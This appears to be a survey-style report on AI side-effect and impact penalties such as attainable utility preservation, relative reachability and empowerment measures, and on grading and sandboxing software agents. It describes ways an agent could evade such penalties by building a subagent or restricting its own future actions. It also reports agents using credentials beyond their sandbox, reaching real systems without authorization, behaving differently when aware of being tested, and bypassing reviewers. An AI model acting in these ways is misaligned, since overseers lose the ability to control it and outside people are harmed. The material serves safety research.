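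The conjecture also covers only a single AI, not harm that many systems cause together. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) cites arguments that automated decision-making can gradually disempower people. If a thousand companies each let an AI system take over one routine decision, no single system gains much power, but people may end up with little say.

Another commenter under TurnTrout's essay objected that even a friendly AI would take control away from people, so "catastrophe" might cover good outcomes too. TurnTrout replied that an agent that helps you get what you want doesn't destroy your ability to get it. On this view, the agent's power matters because of its effect on people, so one could try to measure that effect directly.

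### Protecting other people's abilities

*Be Considerate* proposes using the value functions of others, which estimate how much reward they will obtain after the agent has finished. The agent receives its own reward plus, at the end of its task, α times the value it leaves to others. The *caring coefficient* α sets how much their interests count.

The designer can combine the values of several people in different ways. In one example, six agents take turns with a doll, and the first decides where to leave it. If the extra reward is the average value for the others, the first agent leaves the doll near most of them. If the reward is the lowest value among them, it minimizes the distance for whoever is farthest away. If it gets no credit for raising anyone's value above its starting level, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would harm one of the others. Like relative reachability,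 this third version counts only losses, but it counts losses to other people.

In the main experiment, two agents each have to build a box in a factory that has only one key. In one version, they work at the same time and the second agent follows a fixed policy. The table shows each agent's total reward.

| Caring coefficient | First agent | Second agent | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
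| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the other agent use the key first |

Returning the key leaves the first agent worse off by 1 and the second better off by 90, so it is worthwhile once α exceeds 1/90. Waiting leaves the first agent worse off by a further 8 and the second better off by 8, so it is worthwhile only if α exceeds 1.

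A penalty on the first agent's own abilities would not necessarily achieve this. After building its box, the agent has no use for the key, and if the penalty counts losses as well as gains, the agent may even be penalized for giving up the key. But a measure of other people's value would not discourage an agent from *copying* a key, since everyone else can still use the original.

The method also needs estimates of what other people value, and *Be Considerate* leaves open how to obtain realistic ones. People's rewards may have different scales, so a person whose rewards are numerically larger could outweigh everyone else. The value functions describe what others will obtain with the policies they already follow, so an option that nobody currently plans to use adds no value, even if someone might need it later.

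Measuring *human* empowerment avoids some of these problems because it concerns what people could do and doesn't require knowing their goals. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that minimized a person's empowerment became adversarial, while agents that maximized it became helpful.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing code. An assistant that completes too much may make design decisions that the programmer wanted to make, so the method trains it to write only the predictable part. This is the longest completion whose total likelihood, as estimated by a language model, stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and four successive pieces of text have likelihoods of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their running product is 0.9, 0.81, 0.65 and then 0.32, so the assistant stops after three pieces and the programmer chooses what comes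 next.

Empowering one person can take options away from another, as with the single factory key. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) is about this problem, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes an objective for whole populations that combines power fairly across people and over time. Its measure relies on a model of how people behave, including their limited rationality and what they expect others to do, so an available option that nobody would find can count for less.

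Some objections to penalizing an agent's empowerment also apply to these measures. Giving someone a button that cuts power to a million homes would add 1 bit to that person's empowerment and might leave a million households worse off. A thief's empowerment also rises when an agent leaves an access key in an unprotected file.

A designer could instead add a penalty for other people's losses to the penalty for the agent's gains. In the administrator example, copying the key and destroying it would each have a penalty of 9, and taking it would have a penalty of 18. But the agent would need a model of what the administrator can do, including which files they can open and whether a spare key exists.

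## How an agent could gain power under an attainable-utility penalty

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes the agent in the closing case for copying the access key because copying raises its measured ability as well as its real ability. A very capable agent might find a way to raise its real ability without raising its measured ability. Turner, Krakovna and Stuart Armstrong worked through several such cases on paper, mostly for an agent that plans perfectly and exploits any gap in the formula.

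### Auxiliary loopholes

Turner begins with an agent that can instantly work out the best policy for any reward. Its only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it is switched on. This reward seems a good proxy for power, because resources and control over people would help the agent stay on. Turner thinks the penalty covers all the classic AI catastrophe scenarios if it compares futures after a week's wait instead of a single step.

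But the agent seeks power for its own task. Turner imagines that the agent builds a machine to monitor its behavior. If the agent ever starts acting purely to stay on, the machine limits its chance of survival to what it was before. Its attainable utility for the auxiliary reward therefore doesn't change, and the penalty is zero however powerful the agent becomes at its task.

Turner's fix is to use the task reward itself as the auxiliary reward. The agent then can't get better at its task without its measured ability at that task also rising. Turner argues that this measure still works even though the agent actually maximizes the task reward minus the penalty, because a penalty can only lower the total. The most the agent can obtain with the penalty is never more than the most it could obtain without it, so limiting the unpenalized total also limits the penalized one.

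### The own-reward formula

Turner then made three more changes, the first of which was to ignore immediate reward. The original formula compares action values, which include the reward for the current step, so it would penalize an agent just for earning its reward. The new version compares only what the agent can obtain from the next state onward. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe for the agent to maximize its reward one step at a time.

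The second change was to the scale, the number that the penalty is divided by. The old scale grows with the agent's ability, so it shrinks the penalty for later gains. Turner suggests that later gains should be penalized more, because an agent might go from 50 to 90 percent of the possible reward by being more useful to its designers, but going from 90 to 99 percent probably means taking power from people. The new scale is what the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step.

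Finally, the penalty counts only increases. Turner wanted the agent to be free to follow mild plans, and many of those reduce the most it could obtain. The result is

penalty(s, a) = λ · max(V(after a) − V(after no-op), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, no-op))

V and Q refer to the task reward, and "after" means the expected value of the next state. If the denominator is zero, doing nothing is the best choice, so the agent does nothing.

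In the access-key example, suppose again that the designer has carelessly set a one-time reward of 3 for updating each file. In the open case, the agent has already updated file 1. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives these penalties for copying the key.

| Situation | Increase in attainable task reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Closing case, key opens 9 more files | 25.7 | 1.01λ |
| Closing case, key opens 99 more files | 187.2 | 1.01λ |
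| Open case, key opens 9 more files | 0.26 | 1.01λ |

The penalties are equal because copying the key is the best action in each case, so the numerator and denominator measure the same gain, apart from one step of discounting.

One clear advantage of the new formula is that the agent incurs the full penalty whenever it copies the key. Under the original formula, it could copy the key early, while it could still have waited a step, and incur almost no penalty. With the new formula, a λ above about 25 stops the agent from copying the key in both the open case and the closing case with nine extra files, and the agent can still update file 1 without a penalty.

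The disadvantage is that the penalty no longer depends on what the key opens. For the key to 99 more files, λ has to be above about 183. Turner proposes starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something reasonably helpful. This avoids catastrophe if catastrophic plans incur a penalty at least, say, ten times that of the most drastic plan the designer would accept. But each step has a penalty of at most about λ, so a catastrophic plan incurs ten times the penalty only if it has about ten times as many penalized steps, and copying a very powerful key takes only one step.

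Turner tested the new formula in Correction, the gridworld where the agent can finish its task only by disabling its off-switch. The earlier agent that learned without a model disabled the switch when λ was 1 or less, while the agent using the new formula did so only when λ was 0.125 or less. Reaching the goal no longer had a penalty, so the whole penalty came from the steps leading to it.

A higher λ might also prevent harmless work, which this test could not detect. Suppose a harmless goal worth 1 is nine moves away. Each of the first eight moves brings the agent closer than a no-op would, so each has a penalty of about λ. The ninth collects the reward and has no penalty. The agent walks to the goal only if 8λ is less than 1, so λ must again be below 0.125. If disabling the switch and reaching the goal in Correction takes a similar number of steps, the agent may have left the switch alone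 only because the walk was too long.

### Krakovna's objections and Turner's replies

Krakovna was surprised that Turner had chosen the agent's own reward. Designers add an impact penalty because they suspect the reward is wrong. Random auxiliary rewards are likely to cover many outcomes that matter to people, while a wrong reward may cover few of them. Krakovna did not accept the new version as the default form of AUP and thought the earlier results with random rewards were unlikely to apply to it.

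Turner answered that the penalty relies on the conjecture that catastrophes come from power-seeking, and that it was never meant to preserve human values directly. An agent would seek power for its own reward, so the penalty should measure that reward.

Krakovna worried mainly that the task reward and the penalty now oppose each other directly. Depending on λ, the agent might either do nothing or maximize its reward. The nine-move walk supports this, since the agent stays where it is when λ is 0.2 and takes the same route as an agent with no penalty when λ is 0.1. But an agent that can earn some reward immediately has an option between these two, like the agent that updates file 1 and leaves the key alone.

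Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the basic idea made sense. Turner had described it as optimizing a goal without becoming more able to optimize it, and compared it to telling a factory manager to make lots of paperclips this month without upgrading the machines. Shah replied that this instruction is clear only because Turner specified what the manager may not do, and that it is less clear whether the manager may repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, or switch to a better source of steel. Shah also asked what it would mean to work towards curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions but did not yet have an answer.

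Shah also had a more technical objection. In a fully predictable world, an agent that follows the best policy for its own reward always obtains exactly what it expected, so its expectations never change and it never counts as having become more able. The penalty can only compare its plan with a worse one, such as waiting a step. Auxiliary rewards avoid this problem because the agent isn't pursuing them, so its prospects for them can rise and fall. Shah thought auxiliary rewards were a good, if imperfect, proxy for power, and that the version that uses the agent's own reward had mostly lost this advantage. Shah preferred simpler ways to limit an agent, such as having it stop at a good enough result.

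The own-reward version also doesn't penalize ordinary side effects. An agent that breaks a vase its task doesn't require can still earn as much task reward as before, so the penalty is zero. Krakovna gave the example of an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape, causing a pandemic. The AI is penalized for reading biology textbooks but not for causing the pandemic, unless the pandemic helps it earn more reward.

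Turner agreed that the formula would do poorly in SafeLife and similar environments, but defended it for the narrower purpose of dealing with power-seeking. Turner wanted to address this first because a sufficiently intelligent system might avoid breaking vases to stay out of trouble, but only while people still have power over it. The virus example is a problem for this defense because the AI causes the catastrophe without seeking power. Krakovna added that pandemics and accidental nuclear war can happen without anyone taking over the world first.

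Krakovna and Turner mostly agreed about the evidence. Krakovna noted that the only test was the shutdown gridworld, and Turner accepted that the formula lacked thorough validation. Krakovna proposed a test where an agent could put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, do so while taking it over, or do nothing. With a good penalty, the agent should deliver the strawberry without taking over for some λ, instead of switching directly from taking over to doing nothing. Turner also conceded that Shah and others had given good arguments against the formulas, but still thought there might be a better way to express the idea. Turner didn't consider random rewards a safe alternative for a superintelligent agent, because it could build a device that holds all its auxiliary values constant.

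### Armstrong's subagent problem

Such a device could be a second agent rather than a machine that watches the first. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong shows how an agent could get around the penalty by building one.

The example takes place in a gridworld where the task reward is 1 the first time any robot reaches a blue button. The only auxiliary reward is 1 the first time any robot reaches a red button, which is eight moves from the agent. With γ = 0.9, the agent's attainable utility for the red button is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The agent can build a second robot from three parts that lie next to it.

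Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent programs the robot to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever the agent wants. The agent can still get the red button pressed fastest by walking there itself, so its attainable utility doesn't change while it builds the robot. Once the robot is running, the agent does nothing forever. The actual state and the baseline are then identical at every step, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the robot does.

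An earlier version of the example shows the gain in power more clearly. Any robot that reaches one of several glowing squares can teleport from then on, and the red button can be reached only by teleporting. The penalty keeps the agent at a constant distance from the glowing squares, but the robot that the agent builds goes straight to one.

The inaction baseline is harder to evade. Armstrong first considers a penalty that counts only gains. The agent then incurs a penalty if it gets closer than eight moves to the red button, and the short corridor to the blue button passes right next to the red one. The only route without a penalty is a winding corridor of 28 moves, which makes the task worth 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05. The second robot can take the short corridor in nine moves, for a reward of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, before discounting for the time spent building the robot. Building it is worthwhile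 if it takes fewer than 19 turns.

When the robot is one move from the red button, its ability to press the button is worth 0.9. But the formula measures what the first agent could bring about, and the robot ignores that agent's orders. The first agent is still eight moves from the button, so the measure stays at 0.43. If the robot obeyed when the first agent shouted "go south!", the measure would rise to 0.9. The first agent therefore has to give up some control over the robot to evade the penalty.

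The robot is still not completely free. If it were going to press the red button, the first agent's attainable utility would rise, because that agent could get the auxiliary reward just by waiting. As Armstrong puts it, a rule against being able to do something has turned into a weaker rule against doing it.

In the access key example, suppose there is one auxiliary reward for each file's new version, and the agent can earn task reward by sending the files' contents to an outside address. If the agent copies the key itself, as in the closing case, it becomes able to update nine more files, and the unscaled AUP penalty is 882. If it instead starts a separate program that takes the key, sends out the files, never edits them and accepts no orders, the penalty is zero, because the agent still can't get those nine files updated. The penalty would return if the program did update them, so the auxiliary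 rewards still protect the files from being changed, but they no longer deter the agent from having the key taken.

If the penalty uses absolute differences, the pair has to keep the first agent's ability from falling as well as from rising. Armstrong describes an agent that gives its only set of legs to the robot and then depends on the robot to reach the red button. If the robot stays within eight squares of the button, promises to go there when told, and always takes exactly eight turns to arrive, the agent's attainable utility remains 0.43. The robot has restricted the first agent to exactly the ability it had before, while the two together can do more.

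One possible fix is to add the robot's abilities to the first agent's, but this requires a designer to define in advance what counts as a second agent. Armstrong's counterexample is a boulder that the agent sets rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could do if it decided to turn south, and the same is largely true of a robot with fixed programming.

### The subagent problem with the agent's own reward

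Turner expected the own-reward formula to block this trick. To keep the penalty at zero, the second agent would have to limit the first agent's ability at the task, which seems to defeat the purpose of building the second agent. Armstrong replied with a scheme based on timing, which a commenter, Ofer, had pointed out first.

Suppose the first agent needs five more turns to build the second. If it builds without a break, the second agent spends turn six restraining the first and starts the task on turn seven. If the first agent takes a no-op for one turn, the second is ready one turn later and starts the task immediately, also on turn seven. Both choices lead to the same task reward, so continuing to build has no penalty. Once the second agent is running, the first does nothing, which also has no penalty.

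Armstrong concludes that the second agent is only a vivid example of a more general problem. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future, so an agent that can restrict its own future actions can change what the formula measures. For example, an agent can make itself unable to turn while walking, then go down the short corridor past the red button. Because it can't turn towards the button, its attainable utility for pressing the button does not rise.

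Turner basically agreed and did not know of a design that removes the incentive. Earlier objections to AUP had turned out to be about design choices that could be fixed, so Turner would be surprised if this one were fatal. But this problem had remained through all the revisions, which Turner took as evidence that it is harder to fix than the others.

Part of the difficulty is that designers often want an agent to restrict itself, for example by asking for a key to one file instead of ten or by locking itself out of the payroll. But the penalty also falls when an agent blocks only the policies that the auxiliary rewards would favor and leaves itself free to do everything else.

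The scheme is also difficult for the agent, which has to predict how each auxiliary value depends on the second agent's behavior. With many auxiliary rewards, it has to keep all of those values level at once. Armstrong acknowledges these constraints but points out that the second agent may be very capable. The penalty also doesn't have to reach zero, since building a second agent is worthwhile as soon as it incurs a smaller penalty than the alternatives. These two points support the possibility of such a scheme, but none of the experiments with AUP gave an agent the parts to try it.

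### Whether relative reachability shares the flaw

Two agents together can do at least as much as one of them alone. The pair has therefore lost no more ability than the formula measures for the first agent, and a penalty that limits the measured loss also limits the real one. But the pair may have gained far more ability than the formula measures, so a penalty on gains may miss much of the real gain. The table shows whether Armstrong thinks a second agent defeats each kind of penalty.

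| What the penalty counts | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the world | yes | no |
| Losses of ability | yes | no |
| Gains in ability | yes | mostly |

Every penalty fails under the stepwise baseline because the first agent can do nothing while the second acts. Inaction rollouts largely fix this. They simulate what happens while the first agent waits, including what the second agent does, so the comparison becomes similar to the inaction baseline once the second agent exists.

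Standard relative reachability penalizes only losses of reachability, so with the inaction baseline, a second agent doesn't weaken its protection against damage. But this version doesn't penalize the agent for copying the access key. The version with absolute differences does, and a second agent could evade that part of the penalty just as it evades AUP. Armstrong said the two measures have the same problem formally but not in practice, because AUP is meant to keep the agent's power low, while relative reachability is meant to keep it high.

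Krakovna suspected that the stepwise baseline was the main cause and expected attainable utility to avoid the problem if it used the inaction baseline instead. The corridor example counts against that expectation when the agent gains abilities. Switching to the inaction baseline also brings back offsetting. State distance with the inaction baseline does still work when there is a second agent, but it would miss the copied key.

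### Whether a trained agent pursues its reward

All these arguments concern an agent that maximizes its reward minus the penalty. Turner later added a warning to the own-reward proposal because it treats a reward function as a statement of the agent's goal, which Turner now considers a misconception about how training works. In many training methods, the reward determines how strongly each experience changes the network, and the trained system need not come to value reward.

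Turner limits this claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly towards actions that earned more reward. One critic replied that these methods are the wrong ones to worry about, because an agent that plans with a model of the world will optimize its reward if it is capable enough, and a language model that has learned to imitate such planners might do the same. Another commenter thought the claim was important but overstated, and doubted that the mistake was as common as Turner thought.

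The two main sets of AUP experiments differ in this respect. The gridworld agents with a perfect model searched through possible plans and chose the one with the highest penalized reward. Such an agent would build a helper that avoided the penalty if it could and if it searched far enough ahead. The SafeLife agents learned with PPO, one of the methods Turner had in mind. They had no helper to build, and a loophole in the formula gives little reason to expect that they would look for ways to exploit it in other environments. A loophole could still affect such an agent if the agent came across it during training, because the unpenalized reward would then reinforce whatever the agent had done.

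The caveat weakens the arguments both for and against the penalty. Turner argues that an agent can't gain from power it can't use for its task, but his argument is about the best plan under a formula, and a trained network may not follow that plan. For example, training with a perfect penalty might teach an agent to avoid the shared folder where it used to find keys. The agent could still copy a key from a log file, because it had learned to avoid the folder rather than to avoid gaining access.

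## State comparison in tests of software agents

Language-model agents now do office work through files, accounts and web services, where access keys like the one in the worked example are common. For example, a shared document may contain a password, or a settings file may contain a token. Researchers who test such agents already compare stored data before and after a run, much as a state distance does, to check that the agent did its task and changed nothing else.

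### Grading an agent by what it changed

AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail and the payment service Venmo. An agent uses them by writing code that calls each app's programming interface. According to *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small language models, AppWorld has 750 tasks, and a program grades each one by checking the final database against hand-written assertions. *WorkArena* (2024) tests agents in a web browser on ServiceNow, a platform for office work, and each task has a function that checks the result.

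In both benchmarks, someone decides in advance which facts to check. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) instead allows no changes except those the task calls for. It uses copies of four services, including Slack and Google Calendar, and stores each service's records in database tables. A program saves the tables before and after a run and lists every record that the agent added, deleted or changed. Each difference must match a requirement of the task or fall in a field that the designers chose to ignore, such as a timestamp.

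A run with any other difference scores zero. For example, an agent that meets four of a task's five requirements gets four points, but an agent that meets all five and also renames an unrelated folder gets none. As a training reward, this rule would have the same weakness as the unreachability penalty, because only the first stray change would reduce the reward. Agents can still do ordinary work under the rule, since the best of the nine models that Pysklo and colleagues tested passed 76 percent of the 224 tasks.

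### Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examines whether the two older graders reject runs that do the task but also change something else. Using a method from software testing, Abrich took a correct run, planted one mistake in it and passed the edited run to the benchmark's own grader. A separate check of the saved data showed whether the mistake had taken effect.

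Some of the mistakes left work undone or entered a wrong value. Others added an unrequested change, which in AppWorld meant repeating the run's last write. In one task, the agent has to send Venmo requests to three coworkers who have not paid for a dinner, and the edited run sends one of the requests twice. The table shows how many runs passed despite a confirmed mistake.

| Planted mistake | AppWorld | WorkArena |
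|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | 0 of 168 | 0 of 93 |
| Unrequested change | 6 of 48 | 36 of 36 |

Another 33 AppWorld runs with a repeated write passed, but Abrich did not count them as errors because the repeat added no record. The six confirmed errors came from only two task templates, with three variants each. The tests for those templates never counted the new records. When Abrich added a count to each, the tests rejected all six duplicates and still passed the six correct runs.

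In WorkArena, the unrequested change was an extra field filled in on a form. A script in the web page sets a flag when this happens, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag before the grader reads it. When the grader checked after every entry, it caught every extra field that the run filled first, but it passed all eight runs that filled an extra text or reference field last. A version that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

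Abrich designed the mistakes after reading the graders' code, so the results show that the graders have gaps but don't measure how often agents make such mistakes. The WorkArena result also covers only 12 fields in two kinds of form, because 48 of the 84 planned comparisons could not be completed. But agents do repeat writes without being prompted to. In AppWorld's published baseline runs, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request made the same call twice. All 29 failed, so none received an undeserved pass. The gap could matter more in training, because three reinforcement learning methods compute their rewards from these tests and would give full marks despite the duplicate.

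All the confirmed gaps concern ordinary changes to stored data. A fourth payment request is a table record that Agent-Diff's rule would reject, and it gives the agent no new ability. Abrich did not test a run where the agent kept a password or gave itself a permission, so the study shows only that graders can miss side effects that a better comparison would find. Capability gains are harder to detect because some leave no record in the database.

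### Gains that leave no record

Pysklo and colleagues model a service as a function that takes a request and the current state, and returns a new state and an output. When an agent reads a password in a message, the state does not change, and the password appears only in the output. Their grading compares only the states, so it does not detect that the agent has read the password.

Suppose the comparison in the dinner task covers every record in the apps but not the machine where the agent runs its own code. The agent sends the three requests correctly and also does one of the following.

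| Extra act | Difference in the apps' records | What the agent can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Send one request twice | One more request and a notification | Nothing new |
| Read a message that contains a password | None | Log in to another account |
| Copy the password into a note | One new note | Log in later, even if it forgets the message |
| Start a program on its own machine | None | Act after the run has ended |
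| Stay logged in to a second account | None, unless the app stores sessions as records | Use that account without its password |

The duplicate request produces the largest difference, although it adds no ability. Comparing two snapshots also misses temporary changes. If an agent gives itself access to a folder, reads the contents and then removes the access, the snapshots may be identical.

State comparison can detect some capability gains. One Agent-Diff task asks the agent to create a calendar and give a co-organizer permission to edit it. If the service stores permissions as records, the comparison would show an unrequested permission just as it would show an unrequested message. A designer can also check a login directly, as *WorkArena* does in a task that is complete when the expected user is logged in, but the designer has to think of the check beforehand.

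Forbidding agents to read anything beyond their instructions would rule out most office work. In 66 percent of Agent-Diff's tasks, the agent has to look up the names or numbers of the records it needs. State comparison is also hard to apply when the task itself is reading. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes REAL-bench, a benchmark of simulated websites that compares states to grade tasks that change data, but uses a language model to judge tasks that only retrieve information.

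Each Agent-Diff run also starts in a fresh environment. A password that an agent finds in one run probably has no use in the next, so the agent has little reason to collect passwords. A developer therefore learns little about whether the agent would collect them if it worked in the same office account for months and could reuse them.

### A penalty on harmful favors

*The Helpful Agent Problem* tests a side-effect penalty on language-model agents. The penalty applies to harmful favors and reduced the harmful share from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. In the experiment, two coding agents with separate tasks share a set of files. Each can edit only its own files and has to ask a reviewer for any other change. When the reviewer stops answering, the agents often make changes for each other. In the trap tasks, the obvious change breaks an absent team's software, while a more careful change would not.

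Each agent earned 10 points for every test its own work passed. In the penalty condition, the agents were also told that both would lose 10 points for each of the absent team's tests that failed, and they saw a running record of their losses.

The penalty also reduced the number of favors. Over 200 trap tasks, the agents did 155 favors without the penalty, about 68 of them harmful, and 141 with it, about 34 of them harmful. If the harmful share had stayed at 43.9 percent, doing fewer favors would have prevented only about six harmful ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from agents choosing safer ways to help. The experiment used only one model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, and did not separate the effect of losing points from the effect of being told about the damage.

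This penalty applies only when tests break, so it misses new abilities. In one pair of matched runs, a search indexer needed access to partner keys. Without the penalty, the agent that owned the access settings extended a shared role, which exposed the keys to three services. With the penalty, it created a new role for the indexer alone. This was the better solution, and it broke no tests, so it incurred no penalty. But the indexer could still read keys that it could not read before. AUP with a suitable auxiliary reward would penalize both solutions.

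A second pair concerns computing capacity. A service had 2 of the 10 units in a pool that handled 1,200 messages a second, or 120 per unit. Without the penalty, the owner raised the service's allocation to 6 units, which enlarged the pool to 14, and left the total message rate unchanged, so each unit handled about 86 messages a second. With the penalty, the owner also raised the total rate to 1,680, which kept each unit at 120.

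| | Messages per unit | Capacity of the service | Harm to other teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 120 | 240 | – |
| Allocation raised | 86 | 514 | yes |
| Allocation and total raised | 120 | 720 | no |

The service gains more computing power in the harmless version than in the harmful one, so a designer who wants to limit how much computing power agents acquire cannot rely on a penalty for harm. Everyone involved might be happy with the larger gain, and the agents changed only numbers in a settings file, not real machines.

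### Agents that use access beyond their task

Developers have begun to measure how often agents exceed their intended access. A common test puts the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach, and deliberately leaves a weakness in the sandbox. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that in one such test by the AI company Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5.

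An agent may also reach outside its sandbox without doing anything wrong there. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that, in scenarios built to tempt them, recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases but misbehaved much less often than earlier models. A penalty on harm would not apply to most of those cases, but a penalty on capability gains would apply as soon as the agent had access.

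Low rates in a test are less reassuring if the agent can tell it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal states suggested that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behavior, or by how much.

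Agents have also gained access to real systems by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered outside organizations' systems without authorization. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* also describes how OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

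In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, internet access was intentional. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations.

The Claude models in these incidents were doing security exercises without their usual cyber safeguards. The cases show that agents can acquire and use access nobody meant them to have, but not how often an agent that files invoices would do this. In a milder case, closer to the access key example, Anthropic reported that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 read files beyond its environment, and rated the incident as low severity. Reading a file doesn't change its contents, so a comparison of stored data would probably have shown no difference.

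### Listing what the agent holds

A practical substitute for the option set is an inventory of the agent's permissions, credentials, running programs and computing power. After each action, the designer compares the inventory with the one a no-op would have produced and penalizes additions.

Counting the entries in the inventory would have the same flaw as state distance, since every key would add 1 no matter what it opens. The inventory works better if it lists the resources that each credential opens. Copying the access key then adds 9 files in the closing case, which matches the undiscounted distance in attainable utilities. But it also adds 9 files in the open case, where the agent could have fetched the key at any time.

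Following chains of access removes this error. Suppose a credential opens one folder, and the folder contains a second credential that opens 50 files. A direct count gives the agent 1 resource, while a count that follows the chain gives 51. In the open case, the chain already leads from the shared folder to the key and on to the other nine files, so copying the key adds nothing to the count. This count is a rough measure of reachability that requires a record of what gives access to what, but no model of the rest of the office.

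The inventory's main gap is what the agent knows. If the inventory lists only the credentials that an administrator issued, it omits a password that the agent has merely read. A program could scan what the agent reads for passwords and tokens, though it would miss a secret in an unusual form. The inventory also covers only systems that the administrator can inspect, so it would omit an account that the agent opens elsewhere. The name of a running program does not show what the program can do, so the designer would have to read the code or treat every new program as a gain. The second option would penalize an agent for ordinary work if it writes a script for each task.

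Other agents can give an agent abilities that no permission list contains. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, the platform prevented each agent from editing the other's files, so a permission list would have shown those files as closed. Yet when the reviewer was absent, the files' owner made the change the other agent needed in 29 to 70 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the warm-up tasks. In smaller experiments with GPT-6-Luna, removing the shared message channel reduced the share of tasks with a favor from 86 to 20 percent. Telling agents to make only the changes their own task required reduced it to zero. An agent's abilities therefore depend partly on who can see its requests and how they respond.

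### Testing what the agent could now do

A second approach estimates the agent's abilities by trial. The designer makes two copies of the environment, one after the agent's action and one after a no-op, and has a test agent attempt the same list of tasks in both. If the test agent completes 2 of 20 tasks without the key and 11 with it, the estimated gain is 9 tasks. This method is AUP with observed success in place of learned action values and the list of tasks in place of the auxiliary rewards.

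Trial runs can detect gains that an inventory misses. If the copies include the agent's memory, a password it has read will help the test agent. If they also include other agents, favors those agents owe it can help too. The test agent may also discover that two permissions that seem harmless separately are powerful together.

Agent-Diff lets an agent take up to 40 turns per task. Checking all 40 with 20 trial tasks in two copies would take 1,600 runs, or about $48 at three cents per run, the cost of the benchmark's top-scoring model. A designer could instead check only when the inventory changes or the agent reads something that looks like a credential. With two such moments in a task, the trials would take 80 runs and cost $2.40. They would, however, miss gains that don't trigger a check.

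Small gains are hard to measure this way, because a rise from 2 completed tasks to 3 may be luck. The trials also miss abilities that no task on the list requires, and a weak test agent might fail to use an ability that the real agent would use. Asking a language model to judge the agent's abilities would take fewer resources, but Song and colleagues found that such scores greatly overstated empowerment.

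Also, only some environments can be copied. Agent-Diff can recreate the same starting state for every run. WorkArena uses live ServiceNow systems on remote machines, and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* notes that testers cannot save a snapshot of them or reset them reliably. The same is true of most real accounts. If a trial sends a real payment, it also causes the harm it was meant to predict. An inventory is therefore more practical for work on live services, while trial runs suit sandboxes and testing before release.

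Neither approach yet has the kind of evidence that relative reachability and AUP have from gridworlds. Abrich suggests that the side-effect penalties of Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues could be added to the reward of software agents, but did not train an agent to test this. Pysklo and colleagues grade changes to records, and *The Helpful Agent Problem* penalizes broken tests, so neither study measures how a reachability or attainable-utility penalty would affect software agents.

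A sandbox like Agent-Diff's could host the kind of test proposed for the access key, in which some tasks require the key and others don't. The designers would put a credential in a message the agent has to read, then compare agents trained with one of three penalties, on stored changes, on inventory gains or on trial-run gains. The environment would also have to persist between tasks, so that a credential kept from one task could be useful in a later one.
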